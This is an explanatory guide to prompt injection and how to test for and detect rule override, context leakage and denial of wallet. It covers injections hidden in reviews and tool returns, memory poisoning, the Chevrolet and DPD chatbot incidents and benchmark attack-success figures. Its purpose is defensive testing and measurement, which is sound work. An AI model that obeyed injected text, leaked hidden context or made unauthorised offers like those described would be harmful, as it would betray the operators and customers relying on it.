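# Jailbreaking, context leakage and denial of wallet as outcomes of prompt injection: how to test for, detect and limit them

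## Prompt injection and its three outcomes

Prompt injection is text that makes a large language model follow instructions its deployer did not intend. It affects applications such as support chatbots, search assistants, mail tools and coding agents because they give the model text from sources their builders do not control. A successful injection can make the model break a behavioural rule set by the application's builder (rule override), pass hidden or confidential text to someone not entitled to it (context leakage), or do needless computation that the operator has to pay for (denial of wallet).

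According to the timeline in IBM's *What is a prompt injection attack?*, researchers at the company Preamble found the weakness in May 2022 and reported it confidentially to OpenAI. The data scientist Riley Goodside found it independently and made it public on 11 September, and the programmer Simon Willison named it the next day. Willison explains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that he took the name from SQL injection, an old attack in which someone types database commands into a form field. The database runs them because the application has pasted the field's contents into a command of its own.

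### How an application assembles the context

The developer builds the application and writes its rules, but usually rents the model from a provider such as OpenAI or Anthropic. The host application is ordinary software that sits between the user and the model and gathers all the text the model receives for one reply, called the context. The context normally opens with the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions, which users usually do not see. Descriptions of the tools the model may call often come next, followed by the conversation so far, the user's latest message and any documents found by a search. If the model calls a tool, such as an order look-up, the host application runs it, adds the result (the tool return) to the context and sends the context back to the model. An agent is a model that repeats this loop many times on one task.

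All of this reaches the model as one sequence of tokens. Tokens are the units of text, often parts of words, in which providers measure and bill use. Labels in the sequence mark where each part comes from. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes the labels as also carrying rank: system prompts outrank user messages, and the model should treat tool returns as information, never as commands.

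Older technologies had the same problem of commands and data sharing a channel, and engineers fixed it by separating the two. In *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity*, Schneier (2024) describes how the telephone network once carried control signals on the same line as voices, so a caller could whistle commands to the switch. AT&T redesigned the switch, and from the 1980s commands travelled on a channel that callers could not reach. Parameterised queries similarly protect databases by sending the command and the data separately, so the database never treats the data as a command.

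Language models have no such fix so far. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C explains that a model only predicts the next token from the text so far, without separating instructions from data. Developers can mark the data sections, and providers can train models to prioritise instructions, but the technology still has no built-in distinction between the two. David C thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fully fix the vulnerability. He prefers to compare prompt injection to the "confused deputy" problem, in which an outsider tricks a program into using its privileges on the outsider's behalf.

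Ye and colleagues looked for the missing boundary inside the models. They wrapped identical passages of web text in five different role labels and trained a simple classifier to tell, from the model's internal activations, which label enclosed a passage. Because the words were the same under every label, the classifier could learn only the label's effect. They then ran it on a short conversation about gardening, where its output depended on the style of a passage and hardly at all on the label. It gave passages in the style of the model's private reasoning an average probability of 85% of being reasoning when the labels were correct, 83% when there were no labels, and 85% when the whole conversation was labelled as user text.

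That case study used one small open model, gpt-oss-20b, though the researchers report the same pattern in others. They also ran 1,000 attempts to make agents send out private data. The success rate rose from 2% where the classifier found the least confusion about the source of the injected text to 70% where it found the most. This correlation does not rule out other causes, but it is what one would expect if models identify the speaker largely by how the text sounds.

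### Direct and indirect injection

Prompt injection is direct when the user types the injected text, and indirect when the text is in content that the model reads. In the first months after prompt injection was discovered, nearly all the attention went to people attacking their own chat sessions. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres et al., 2023) pointed out that a model which reads web pages or mail exposes its user to anyone who can write a web page or send mail. The paper demonstrated the attack on Microsoft's Bing Chat, where text that the user couldn't see on a page they had open could influence the model. David C gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score CVs, one of which contains hidden text addressed to the model. The candidate doesn't need access to the recruiter's system to do this.

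The difference matters because it changes who the attacker and the victim are. In a direct injection, the user is normally the attacker, and the operator can at least tie the attempt to an account or session. In an indirect injection, the user may be a customer asking an ordinary question, and the account in the logs belongs to the victim. Greshake and colleagues also describe an intermediate case, where a user copies text from an attacker's website and pastes it into a chatbot. This is direct injection because the user enters the text, but the attacker has tricked them into doing so.

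### The three outcomes in an imagined shop

Suppose an online outdoor clothing shop has an assistant that answers customers' questions. The system prompt limits discounts to 10%. It also includes, for the assistant's guidance only, the fact that staff may offer up to 25% on last season's stock. The assistant can look up customer records, which hold names, addresses and orders, and it reads product reviews to answer questions about fit and quality. The shop rents the model and pays by the token.

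In a rule override, a customer of this shop might type an injection that makes the assistant offer 60% off a tent. How much the shop loses depends on the software around the model. If the assistant can issue discount codes, the shop loses the money at checkout. If the checkout calculates prices itself, the discount isn't applied, but the shop has to deal with an angry customer who has a screenshot of the offer. The injection could also be in a product review and make the assistant steer shoppers away from a jacket. The shop would then lose sales, and shoppers who had done nothing unusual would get bad advice.

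Context leakage could mean that the assistant recites its system prompt. Customers would learn about the 25%, and some would hold out for it, which would probably cost the shop a modest amount. It could also mean that a stranger sees one customer's address and order history. This harms the customer first, and then the shop, which has to deal with complaints, notifications and perhaps a regulator's letter. The second leak is much more serious, but the two may look alike in a log.

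Denial of wallet raises the shop's bill. Suppose, with invented figures, that an ordinary answer about the jacket uses 2,000 tokens at $5 per million, or one cent. Injected text in a review makes the assistant do long, pointless work, and the same question now uses 80,000 tokens, or 40 cents. Cost amplification is resource use under attack divided by a stated baseline. With the ordinary answer as the baseline, it is 40 here. If 5,000 shoppers ask about the jacket in a week, the shop pays the provider $2,000 for those answers instead of $50. The attacker gains nothing except this damage, and the shoppers see at most a slow reply. Much of the extra use may be reasoning tokens, which a model produces on the way to an answer and which the provider bills but often does not display.

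One outcome can also make another easier to achieve. IBM notes that attackers can imitate a leaked system prompt, even one that contains no secrets, and that a model is more likely to comply with input that resembles its system prompt.

### Two meanings of jailbreaking

"Jailbreaking" has two meanings. It can mean defeating the provider's safety training, so that the model helps someone make a weapon, for example, when it would otherwise refuse. It can also mean overriding a rule that a developer wrote for one application, such as the shop's limit on discounts. Here it has the second meaning, for which "rule override" is a plainer name.

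The provider's safety rules and the shop's own rules need separate tests. No provider has trained its model on this shop's discount limit, and an offer of 60% off a tent is harmless text by a provider's standards. A model could therefore refuse every dangerous request in a safety benchmark and still offer that discount.

Writers also disagree about how jailbreaking relates to injection. Willison (2024) insists that they are different. In his account, injection attacks applications that combine a developer's trusted text with someone else's untrusted text, while jailbreaking attacks the safety filters built into the model. IBM also calls them distinct techniques, though each can help the other. However, its example of a safeguard is a developer's rule against profanity in a translation app's system prompt, not a filter built into the model. SC Media, a security trade outlet, reports that the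 Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, considers jailbreaking a subset of injection. Guidance from AWS Labs instead treats injection as a type of jailbreaking. Ye and colleagues say the two overlap, and they count a chat jailbreak as injection only if it imitates a source of higher rank.

"Injection" describes how the attacker's text gets its influence, and "jailbreaking" describes which restraint fails. Someone who persuades a bare model, with no application around it, to ignore its safety training has jailbroken it without injecting anything in Willison's sense. An injection that forwards a customer's address need not involve the safety training at all. Published "jailbreak success rates" usually measure harmful answers that the provider's training should have prevented, so they are of little use for estimating how often an attacker could get an application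 to give discounts it shouldn't.

### Where the other names come from

Perez and Ribeiro (2022), in *Ignore Previous Prompt*, gave the first two outcomes their early names, goal hijacking and prompt leaking. They found that simple handwritten inputs were enough to cause both in OpenAI's GPT-3. *Survey of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models Revealed by Adversarial Attacks* (2023) describes goal hijacking as an attempt to make the model print a chosen phrase instead of doing its job, and prompt leaking as an attempt to get all or part of the system prompt.

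Goal hijacking and prompt leaking are narrower terms than jailbreaking and context leakage as used here. The shop's assistant could break the discount rule while still answering questions politely and competently, which would not be goal hijacking in the original sense. A test for prompt leaking alone would miss a stranger's address, because it comes from a tool return. Greshake and colleagues covered a wider range of attacks in February 2023, when they introduced the term indirect prompt injection. Their list of possible harms included data theft and attacks on availability.

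The term "denial of wallet" predates prompt injection and comes from cloud computing. In *Denial of Wallet*, Kelly, Glavin and Barrett (2021) studied serverless platforms, where a customer uploads small functions and pays for each run. In an ordinary denial-of-service attack, a flood of requests overwhelms the server and takes the site down. A serverless platform handles the flood by starting more copies of the function, so the site stays up but the owner is billed for every run. Kelly and colleagues defined the attack as the deliberate, mass and continual triggering of such functions until the victim is financially exhausted. The phrase had already appeared in an OWASP report on serverless security, and other writers had used "financial exhaustion" or "denial of capital". At the time, Kelly and colleagues knew of no publicly recorded attack.

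Kelly and colleagues also expected slow attacks to be hard to detect, since a steady trickle of requests can look like legitimate traffic. *A Comprehensive Review of Denial of Wallet Attacks in Serverless Architectures* (2025) likewise attributes the difficulty of detection to the service often performing normally during an attack. The same difficulty applies to the shop, but the emphasis on the volume of requests applies less well. A serverless attacker raises the bill largely through the number of calls, although longer run times help, whereas an injection can make a single call expensive while innocent customers supply the traffic.

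### The outcomes in the OWASP list

OWASP had added the cloud term "denial of wallet" to its guidance on language models by the 2025 edition. SC Media's *OWASP warns of ‘unbounded consumption’ risks in AI models* describes an entry that lists it next to denial of service. OWASP (2026) published the current edition of its Top 10 for LLM Applications in August 2026, with a ranking that draws on both expert opinion and incident records. Prompt injection is first, unbounded consumption sixth and hidden context exposure eighth, according to an SC Media article produced in partnership with OWASP.

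These categories do not match the three outcomes one for one. Prompt injection is on the list, but it is a cause. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* defines it as input that alters the model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend, whether or not the person who supplied it meant harm. Rule override has no entry of its own. It fits best under prompt injection, or under excessive agency, ranked third, when the assistant has more power than its job requires.

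According to Invicti, a security vendor, OWASP renamed the 2025 entry "System Prompt Leakage" to hidden context exposure and widened it to cover any hidden operational context. Hidden context is the part of the context not meant for the user. SC Media's examples include the system prompt, developer instructions, tool descriptions and policy information. The shop's 25% note falls under this entry, which is ranked eighth, but a customer's address falls under sensitive information disclosure, which is ranked second. A reviewer who reads only the entry on hidden context will therefore miss the more serious of the shop's two leaks.

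Unbounded consumption moved up from tenth place. It covers any excessive and uncontrolled use of a model, including use that takes a service down or helps an attacker copy the model. Denial of wallet is the financial part. Invicti adds that the new edition stresses the drain on resources from reasoning models and cost asymmetry, the gap between what an attack costs to mount and what it costs the victim. None of these consequences requires an injection, either. For example, a faulty script that calls the shop's assistant all night produces the same kind of bill.

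### Two basic measures

The attack success rate is the share of attempts that reach the attacker's stated goal. In one experiment, Ye and colleagues gave an agent access to a file of secrets and asked it to summarise a web page containing an injection. An attempt counted as a success only if the agent uploaded the file to a remote server. Across 100 attempts, ordinary injections succeeded 0–2% of the time on most models and 26% of the time on gpt-oss-20b.

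Such a figure depends on the goal, and a looser goal, such as any mention of the file's contents, could have given a higher rate. It also depends on the number of attempts. No successes in 100 independent attempts is still compatible, at the usual 95% confidence, with a true rate of almost 3%. Most of all it depends on the attacks, because a low rate means only that most of these particular attempts failed. Ye and colleagues cite work from 2025 in which human testers reached success rates near 100% against models with almost perfect benchmark scores.

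The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that a detector flags. If the shop runs a detector over 2,000 messages that staff have found harmless and it flags 30, the rate is 1.5%. One of the 30 might come from a customer who asked the assistant to disregard her last message because she had meant the blue jacket. IBM warns that filters that compare input with known injections can block harmless messages and still miss new attacks.

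Because attacks are rare in most traffic, a false alarm rate of 1.5% can mean that most alarms are false. If the shop receives 100,000 harmless messages in a week, the detector raises 1,500 false alarms. If it also catches all of that week's 20 real attacks, only one alarm in 76 is genuine, so someone has to read 75 false alarms for each real attack.

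## Testing whether injected text can override a developer's rules

A rule-override test feeds injected text to an application many times and counts how often the application breaks its developer's rules. The tester needs the whole application, including its system prompt, tools and documents, because two applications built on the same model can behave quite differently. Providers publish scores for how well their models resist injection. These scores help a developer choose a model, but they don't replace testing the application's own rules, such as an outdoor shop's discount limit.

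### Two failures in public

In December 2023, visitors to the website of Chevrolet of Watsonville, a car dealer in California, got its sales chatbot to write computer code and recommend other makes of car. The chatbot ran on ChatGPT and came from Fullpath, which sells software to dealers. One visitor, Chris Bakke, told it to agree with whatever a customer said. It then accepted his offer of one dollar for a new Chevrolet Tahoe and called the deal legally binding. The public learned of this from screenshots on social media. The dealer took the chatbot down, and there is no report that anyone got a car at that price.

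The parcel company DPD had a similar failure in Britain the following month. Ashley Beauchamp, a musician in London, was looking for a missing parcel. When the chatbot couldn't help, he experimented with it and got it to swear at him and write a poem about how bad DPD was. His screenshots had about 800,000 views within a day. DPD blamed an error that followed a system update the day before, and switched off the AI part of its chat while it worked on a repair. Apart from that interruption, the only harm again seems to have been embarrassing text.

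Neither company published its system prompt, so outsiders can only infer which rules failed. The dealer presumably wanted its chatbot to stick to the dealership's business and leave prices to the sales staff. DPD presumably wanted its chatbot to be polite and not to criticize DPD. The companies may not have written all of these rules down.

Both cases were direct injections by people who wanted an audience, which is probably why they are well known. A customer who quietly obtained a real discount would have no reason to post about it. The two cases therefore show that such failures happen, but provide very little evidence about their frequency or usual cost.

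### Running the test

The tester first words each rule so that two people reading the same log would agree on whether the assistant broke it. "Don't be too generous with discounts" is too vague for this, but "Never issue a discount code above 10%" works because the checkout records every code. "Never offer more than 10%" is harder to judge, since a lower price or a free second item can also be an offer, and the tester has to decide in advance which of these count. When a log can't show whether the assistant met a goal, the tester needs a substitute that can be checked. For example, if the shop wants its assistant to be fair about products, the tester can check whether an answer about a jacket's waterproofing agrees with the manufacturer's data sheet.

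Testers then need to rank the rules by the harm a breach would cause. For the shop, a discount code above 10% is worse than an offer that the checkout won't honour, and a poem about tents comes last because it does no harm unless somebody posts it. The ranking determines how many times the test tries to break each rule and how many breaches the shop can accept. It also has to change when the software does. The Chevrolet chatbot's promise was just a joke because the chatbot could only talk, but it would have been expensive if the chatbot had been able to complete a sale.

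Before adding any attack, the tester measures normal performance. Suppose, with invented figures, that the shop's assistant answers 184 of 200 ordinary customer questions (92%) correctly and within the rules. In two of the other 16, it offers 15% off without being pressed to. Without this baseline, the tester would later blame injection for a fault the assistant already had.

The next step is to add injected content to a copy of the application that has invented customers and no live payments. The content should go wherever an outsider can write. For the shop, that means the customer's own message, product reviews, delivery notes in customer records and any text a customer might copy in from elsewhere. The tester states the goal of each attempt beforehand, for instance that a discount code above 10% appears in the checkout log, so that the definition of a breach can't shift after a strange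 reply. Checking the log is also safer than using a second language model to judge the result, because that model would have to read the attacker's text too.

Each case needs many runs because models usually choose their next token with some randomness, so the same input can be harmless nine times and cause a breach the tenth time. Suppose the tester builds 20 scenarios, each a customer's question with injected text in one particular place, and runs each one 50 times. The assistant breaks the discount rule in 30 of the 1,000 attempts, a success rate of 3% for the injected text. All 30 breaches come from four scenarios that involve delivery notes. The assistant fails 15% of the time in those four and never in the other 16, a difference that the 3% average doesn't show. The shop could deal with most of this by keeping delivery notes out of the context.

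The tester also measures how much less useful the assistant becomes under attack. Suppose it answered correctly and kept the discount rule in 780 of the 1,000 attempts, or 78%, compared with 92% without an attack. In another 190 attempts, it kept the rule but gave a wrong answer, went off topic or refused to help. Those attempts would count as successes for an attacker who only wanted to make the assistant useless. The tester also needs this measure to catch bad fixes, because an assistant that refuses every question never breaks the discount rule.

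The tester reruns both the ordinary questions and the attacks after a fix, and after each change to the system prompt, the tools or the model. According to DPD, its chatbot had worked properly for years, then failed within a day of an update.

### Training models to rank instructions by source

Providers train models to respect the ranking of system prompt, user message and tool return, so a developer's rules start with an advantage. In *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI described a way to do this with two kinds of training examples. For examples without a conflict, they split one request into parts, placed the parts at different ranks and trained the model to carry out the whole request. For examples with a conflict, they trained the model to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked instruction. The model has to learn to tell the two cases apart,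 because a model that ignored everything a user asked would be secure but useless.

They trained GPT-3.5 Turbo this way and reported that it resisted attacks better on all their security tests, by up to 63%. Resistance to jailbreaks, which the training examples had left out, rose by more than 30%. The model also refused some harmless requests that resembled attacks.

Tests in 2025 found that models followed the ranking of instructions poorly. *IHEval* (Zhang and colleagues, 2025) contains 3,538 examples in nine tasks, some with instructions that agree across the ranks and some with instructions that conflict. Every model did much worse when instructions conflicted, and the best open model resolved only 48% of the conflicts correctly. *Control Illusion* (Geng and colleagues, 2025) found that models did not reliably follow the system prompt even in conflicts as simple as the system prompt and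 the user asking for different formats. Wording that appealed to authority or expertise influenced the models more than whether an instruction came from the system or the user. This fits the finding of Ye and colleagues that models judge the source of a passage largely by its style.

By 2026 OpenAI had a better result. In *IH-Challenge* it reported training GPT-5 mini on a new set of conflicting instructions while a second process kept generating new attacks. The model's average score on 16 tests of instruction ranking rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. OpenAI also noted that a model that can't carry out an instruction looks the same as one that has ranked it too low, which is another reason for the shop to measure normal performance first. The 94.1% is also an average across tests, and a persistent attacker will look for the cases where the model still fails.

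Even a model that ranked sources perfectly would be vulnerable to pasted text, because rank depends on where text enters. If a customer copies a message from a website and pastes it into the chat, the message gets the customer's rank. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model is more likely than earlier models to follow malicious instructions in text that users paste into their own prompts, even though it did as well as Claude Opus 5 or better on every injection test reported there. Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026) explains that this is hard to prevent because a tool return is marked as coming from elsewhere, whereas the model can judge a pasted message only by its words. Digital Matters found no figure for how much resistance to pasted instructions declined.

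Anthropic's launch announcement, *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), reports that the new model resists injection better than Opus 5, which is true of the tests with web pages and tools. However, *Prompting Claude Opus 5.5*, Anthropic's guide for developers, lists the handling of pasted text among the behaviours that differ between the two models. An application where staff paste in customers' emails might still become less safe after the upgrade, and only a test with pasted text would reveal it.

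Ranking instructions also can't enforce a rule that the developer never wrote. If the Chevrolet dealer's system prompt didn't mention prices, the instruction to agree with customers didn't conflict with any higher-ranked instruction.

### Benchmarks that score the task and the attack

*AgentDojo*, which Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues published in 2024, applied the same two measures, breaches and lost usefulness, to agents. It has 97 user tasks in four simulated settings: an office with mail and a calendar, a workplace chat, a bank and a travel agency. Pairing these tasks with attackers' goals gives 629 security cases. In each case, the agent works on a legitimate request and encounters injected text in a tool's output. Ordinary code then checks the state of the simulated environment, such as which account received a payment.

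AgentDojo gives three scores. Benign utility is the share of tasks that the agent completes when nobody attacks. Utility under attack is the share of security cases in which it completes the user's task without any harmful side effects. Attack success rate is the share of the same security cases in which the attack succeeds. In the invented test of the shop, these scores would be 92%, 78% and 3%.

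In AgentDojo, the best agents in 2024 completed fewer than 66% of the tasks without an attack, and attacks against them succeeded in fewer than 25% of cases. Adding a separate injection detector lowered the attack success rate to 8%. Task completion and attack success should be read together, since some weaker models resisted attacks partly because they could not have carried out the attacker's task. Replacing such a model with a more capable one can raise an application's attack success rate even if nothing else changes.

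An AgentDojo case is short, and the attacker places the text once. *AgentLAB* (2026) covers attacks that unfold over many steps and adjust to what the agent does. It has 644 cases in 28 environments and five types of attack. One type, objective drifting, gradually moves the agent away from its task. Another, memory poisoning, plants text in what the agent stores for later use. Agents remained highly susceptible, and defences designed for single exchanges did not reliably stop these longer attacks. If the shop's assistant remembers customers between visits, a test that starts every conversation afresh would miss an injection that is stored during one visit and takes effect in a later one.

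### Figures from the system cards

A system card is the report a provider publishes with a new model, and some cards now give injection rates by number of attempts. The most detailed recent figures are in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, dated 1 September. Anthropic has since released Claude Fable 5.2 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026), so these figures apply to the previous version.

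The security firm Gray Swan built a benchmark with the British and American government AI testing bodies and with model developers. It has 37 scenarios in which an attacker uses injected text to try to make an agent do irreversible harm, such as sending out private data or moving money. Gray Swan selected 1,804 attacks from public competitions, choosing ones that worked across several models. An attacker's chance of success against Fable 5.1 was 0.1% with one attempt, 0.7% with ten and 1.0% with 15. Against Opus 5, it was 0.4%, 3.6% and 4.8%. The Claude models ran with Anthropic's general blocking filters but without its specific protections against injection.

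Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash had the best result of any model from another company, at 9.2% with 15 attempts. Most of the others were between 24% and 53%. Anthropic doesn't single out an OpenAI model in its discussion, but The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reported rates as high as 92% for models such as GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro on an earlier Gray Swan benchmark.

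These comparisons between companies need some caution. Anthropic understands that Gray Swan tested the other models through their public services, which may or may not include extra safeguards. Anthropic also left out models that had been targets in the competitions, because attackers had tailored their attacks to them, which would have made the comparison unfair. Still, these details can't easily explain a gap as wide as 1% to 24%, so it is reasonable to consider the gap when choosing a model for an agent that reads untrusted text.

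The card also reports tests with adaptive attackers. Shade, a Gray Swan tool, learns from its attempts against earlier Claude models on a set of scenarios, then attacks newer models on the same scenarios. Anthropic says this deliberately favours the attacker, since real attackers rarely get to practise on the target's exact tasks. Anthropic ran the tests with and without probes, which inspect tool results for injected instructions before the model acts on them. For the browser test, it used auto mode, a stronger safeguard that combines the probes with a check on the agent's actions.

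| Test of Claude Fable 5.1 | Attempts per scenario | Without injection safeguards | With injection safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, older Shade attacker | 200 | 9.26% of attempts; 31 of 40 scenarios | 2.05%; 18 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger Shade attacker | 200 | 56.87%; 38 of 40 | 12.80%; 36 of 40 |
| Controlling a computer's screen, Shade | 200 | 0.07%; 2 of 14 | 0.07%; 2 of 14 |
| Web browser, attacks found on an older model | 10 | 2.64%; 10 of 110 | 0%; 0 of 110 |

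The two coding rows differ only in the attacker. Gray Swan trained the stronger version for longer and on more varied attacks, and the success rate against the same model rose from 9% to 57%. The order of the models also changed. The success rate against Opus 5 with reasoning on rose from 2.68%, much lower than Fable 5.1's, to 90.93%, much higher. A buyer who relied on the older test would have picked the model that is more vulnerable to the stronger attacker.

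Which kind of task is riskiest depends on the attack. On the Gray Swan benchmark, which uses fixed attacks, Fable 5.1 was most vulnerable when controlling a screen, with an attack success rate of 4.1% after 15 attempts, compared with 0.3% for coding. With Shade, coding was more vulnerable than screen control. Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, showed a pattern closer to the Gray Swan results. VentureBeat reports that it withstood all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, but that a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time in screen control.

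The zero in the browser row is encouraging, but the attackers developed their attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, and nobody adapted them to auto mode. The result is good evidence that auto mode stops known kinds of attack, but much weaker evidence that it would stop an attacker who has studied it. Anthropic itself warns that fixed sets of known attacks can create a false sense of security.

According to the card, when Fable 5.1's filters for hacking or biology react to a request, an older model answers instead. In the older coding test, Claude Opus 4.8 gave 95% of the valid responses. None of the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered directly led to a successful attack, so the 9.26% figure mostly measures Opus 4.8. The combined figure is the right one for a user of the product, who is exposed to both models, but a developer looking for the cause would need to log which model answered.

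Gray Swan discovered that runs labeled "without thinking" in earlier cards had used reasoning, because a default setting had changed. Even a specialist firm can misread its own settings, so the shop should save the full configuration with every test run.

All of these tests measure whether injected text can make an agent cause serious harm that any deployer would object to. A model may well be more suspicious of a request to send out passwords than of one to be generous to a customer, so it could fail more often on the shop's discount limit than on these tests.

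### From one attempt to many

Attackers can usually try more than once, so even a low success rate per attempt can give them a high chance of succeeding at least once. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent. The probability that 100 attempts all fail is 0.99^100, or about 0.37, so the attacker has about a 63% chance of at least one success. With 300 attempts, the chance rises to 95%. In general, for a success rate *p* and *k* attempts, the probability of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

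Published figures show that real attempts are not independent. The Decoder reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. The formula, which assumes independence, predicts 38% for ten, fairly close to the reported figure, but 99% for 100. The measured 63% matches the result of the 1% example only by coincidence. In the older coding test of Fable 5.1, a success rate of 9.26% over 200 independent attempts would almost certainly have broken all 40 scenarios, but nine were still unbroken after 200 attempts each.

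The main reason is that scenarios differ in how vulnerable they are. Suppose the attack works 10% of the time in one scenario out of ten and never works in the other nine. The average is still 1% per attempt. After 100 attempts, the attacker has almost certainly broken the weak scenario and none of the others, so the share of broken scenarios is about 10%, while the formula gives 63%. For a given average rate, such differences can only lower the share below the formula's result. Successes in the browser test were also clustered, with all 29 in ten of the 110 environments, where the attack worked 29% of the time.

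If a model detects one phrasing of an attack, it will probably detect a slight variation too, so testing the variation adds little. A tester who runs one injection 300 times without a breach has learned a lot about that injection but hardly anything about others. It is usually better to divide the 300 runs among 30 different injections.

By contrast, a person who reads each reply and adjusts the next attempt can do better than the formula predicts, because their success rate rises as they learn. The formula is therefore only a rough guide to how fast risk can grow, and a real attacker may do better or worse. Measured success rates at 10, 100 or 200 attempts are more reliable where they are available. Making many attempts also gives the operator more chances to notice, at least when they all come from one account.

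An indirect injection avoids that last problem for the attacker. If the injected text sits in a product review and 5,000 shoppers ask about the product, the attacker gets 5,000 attempts, each from a different innocent shopper's account. At an average success rate of 1%, the shop should expect about 50 breaches, whether or not the attempts are independent. If they are not independent, the breaches may be clustered, so that the review does nothing for months and then causes hundreds of breaches in the week after a model update.

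## Detecting broken rules in a running application

A test before launch covers only the attacks the tester thought of, so the operator also needs checks on live traffic. They can go in three places. A check on incoming text looks for injected instructions before the model reads them. A check on replies compares each one with the developer's rules before the user sees it. A check on actions compares each proposed tool call with fixed limits, or with what the user asked for, before the host application carries it out.

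Suppose a product review makes the shop's assistant issue a code for 60% off a tent. A check on incoming text might flag the review, and a check on replies might flag the offer, but both depend on interpreting text. A check on actions only has to compare the 60% discount with the 10% limit.

### Checking incoming text

An injection classifier is usually a small language model that scores how closely a text resembles an injection. If the score is above a threshold, the host application drops the text or holds it for review. A developer can add a classifier without changing the model or the rest of the application. But the classifier receives only the text, not the model's response to it, so an alarm indicates a possible injection attempt and not whether the assistant broke a rule. A classifier also can't catch breaches that happen without an injection, such as the two unprompted 15% offers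 in the shop's baseline test.

*BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) compared 19 detection systems on 2,228 prompts, including 462 injections. PIGuard, an open classifier, caught 92.1% of the injections and wrongly flagged 0.3% of the harmless prompts. Lakera Guard, a commercial service, caught 95.6% but wrongly flagged 14.4%. The larger version of Meta's Prompt Guard 2 caught about 58% with almost no false alarms. General-purpose models caught at most 69.2%, but they were instructed to look for harmful requests, not injections. PIGuard was also fast and inexpensive. It took about 0.03 seconds per prompt on most of the test sets and about a second on one with very long prompts, and it cost roughly two cents per 1,000 prompts.

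The figures that make PIGuard look like the obvious choice come from prompts of the kind that users type, but much of what the shop's assistant reads comes from tools. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, tested 15 classifiers on tool returns and got very different results. Liu ran the correct tool calls for AgentDojo's tasks with no attack and no language model involved, so every return was certain to be harmless. At its default threshold, PIGuard flagged 29.5% of these returns, including a message confirming a password change. Since a task usually needs several returns, dropping the flagged ones would have stopped 59.8% of the tasks.

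Liu then inserted published attacks, repeated the calls and counted a return as injected if it had changed. A second test used τ-bench, which simulates customer service at a retailer and an airline, and placed the attacks in product names. The third test, BIPIA, contains emails, tables and answers to coding questions. To make the classifiers comparable, Liu set each one's threshold to give a 1% false positive rate on the harmless texts in each test.

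| Classifier | AgentDojo: caught at 1% false positives (432 injected) | τ-bench: caught at 1% (584 injected) | BIPIA: caught at 1% (2,435 injected) | False positives on AgentDojo at the default threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% | 0.0% |
| Wolf Defender | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% | 0.9% |
| Prismor | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% | 6.5% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% | 0.6% |
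| Sheltron | 20.1% | 95.2% | 57.2% | 10.6% |
| PIGuard | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% | 29.5% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% | 30.1% |

PIGuard is the best on BIPIA and among the worst on AgentDojo. Its published training data, which include 1,116 BIPIA inputs, explain much of this difference. None of the attacks in Liu's BIPIA test were among those inputs, but the test attacks came from the same source and sat in the same kinds of document. PIGuard's training data also include 53 of the 62 attacks that Liu used in τ-bench, though only as short prompts. PIGuard caught 52.1% of the tool returns containing those 53 attacks and 55.8% of those containing the other nine. So training on an attack's wording didn't help PIGuard detect the attack inside a tool return. Horizon-Labs led both agent tests, although Liu found none of their attacks in its training data. Its developers had trained it on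 injections inside documents and tool returns.

The shop should therefore try several classifiers on its own reviews, delivery notes and customer records before choosing one. It can measure false alarms first, since that requires only harmless traffic. The classifiers also ranked in a fairly similar order on false alarms in both agent benchmarks, but not on detection.

Even the better classifiers miss some kinds of attack. On BIPIA, every classifier except PIGuard missed most of the injections that asked for a harmless but unrelated task. In the shop, such a task might be writing a poem about tents. A classifier built to detect injections may also miss attempts to extract a system prompt. In *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* (2026), DataSentinel caught only 38.3% of these attempts. Published defences have done much worse against attackers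 who adapt to them, so Liu treats all of these detection rates as upper bounds.

A false alarm does less damage if the application keeps the suspicious text and adds a warning. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes probes that do this for the company's coding agent. When a tool returns suspicious text, the agent receives it with a note to distrust it and return to the user's request. The agent can then still finish the task after a false alarm, but it also reads the injection when the alarm is real.

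### How many alarms are real

Most alarms were false at the shop's assumed false positive rate of 1.5%, and the same can happen with a much better detector. Suppose an application receives 1,000,000 inputs, of which 100 contain an injection. A detector catches 90% of the injections and wrongly flags 0.5% of the other inputs. It raises 90 real alarms and about 5,000 false ones, so only about one alarm in 57 is real. At a minute per alarm, a reviewer would need about 85 hours to find the 90 injections, and the detector would still miss the other ten.

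This detector is right about 99.5% of the inputs, but a detector that never flagged anything would be right about 99.99% of them. Catching more injections would hardly change the reviewer's work, because even if the detector caught all 100, there would still be about 50 false alarms for each real one. For half the alarms to be real, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.009%.

Few published tests are large enough to measure such a low rate. One of the six test sets in *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) has 50 harmless samples. A detector that raised no false alarms on those 50 could still have a false positive rate of almost 6%, at 95% confidence. The shop would need about 600 harmless inputs in a row without a false alarm to show that its own detector's rate is below 0.5%, and about 30,000 to show that it is below 0.01%. Ordinary traffic can supply these inputs if someone confirms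 that they are harmless.

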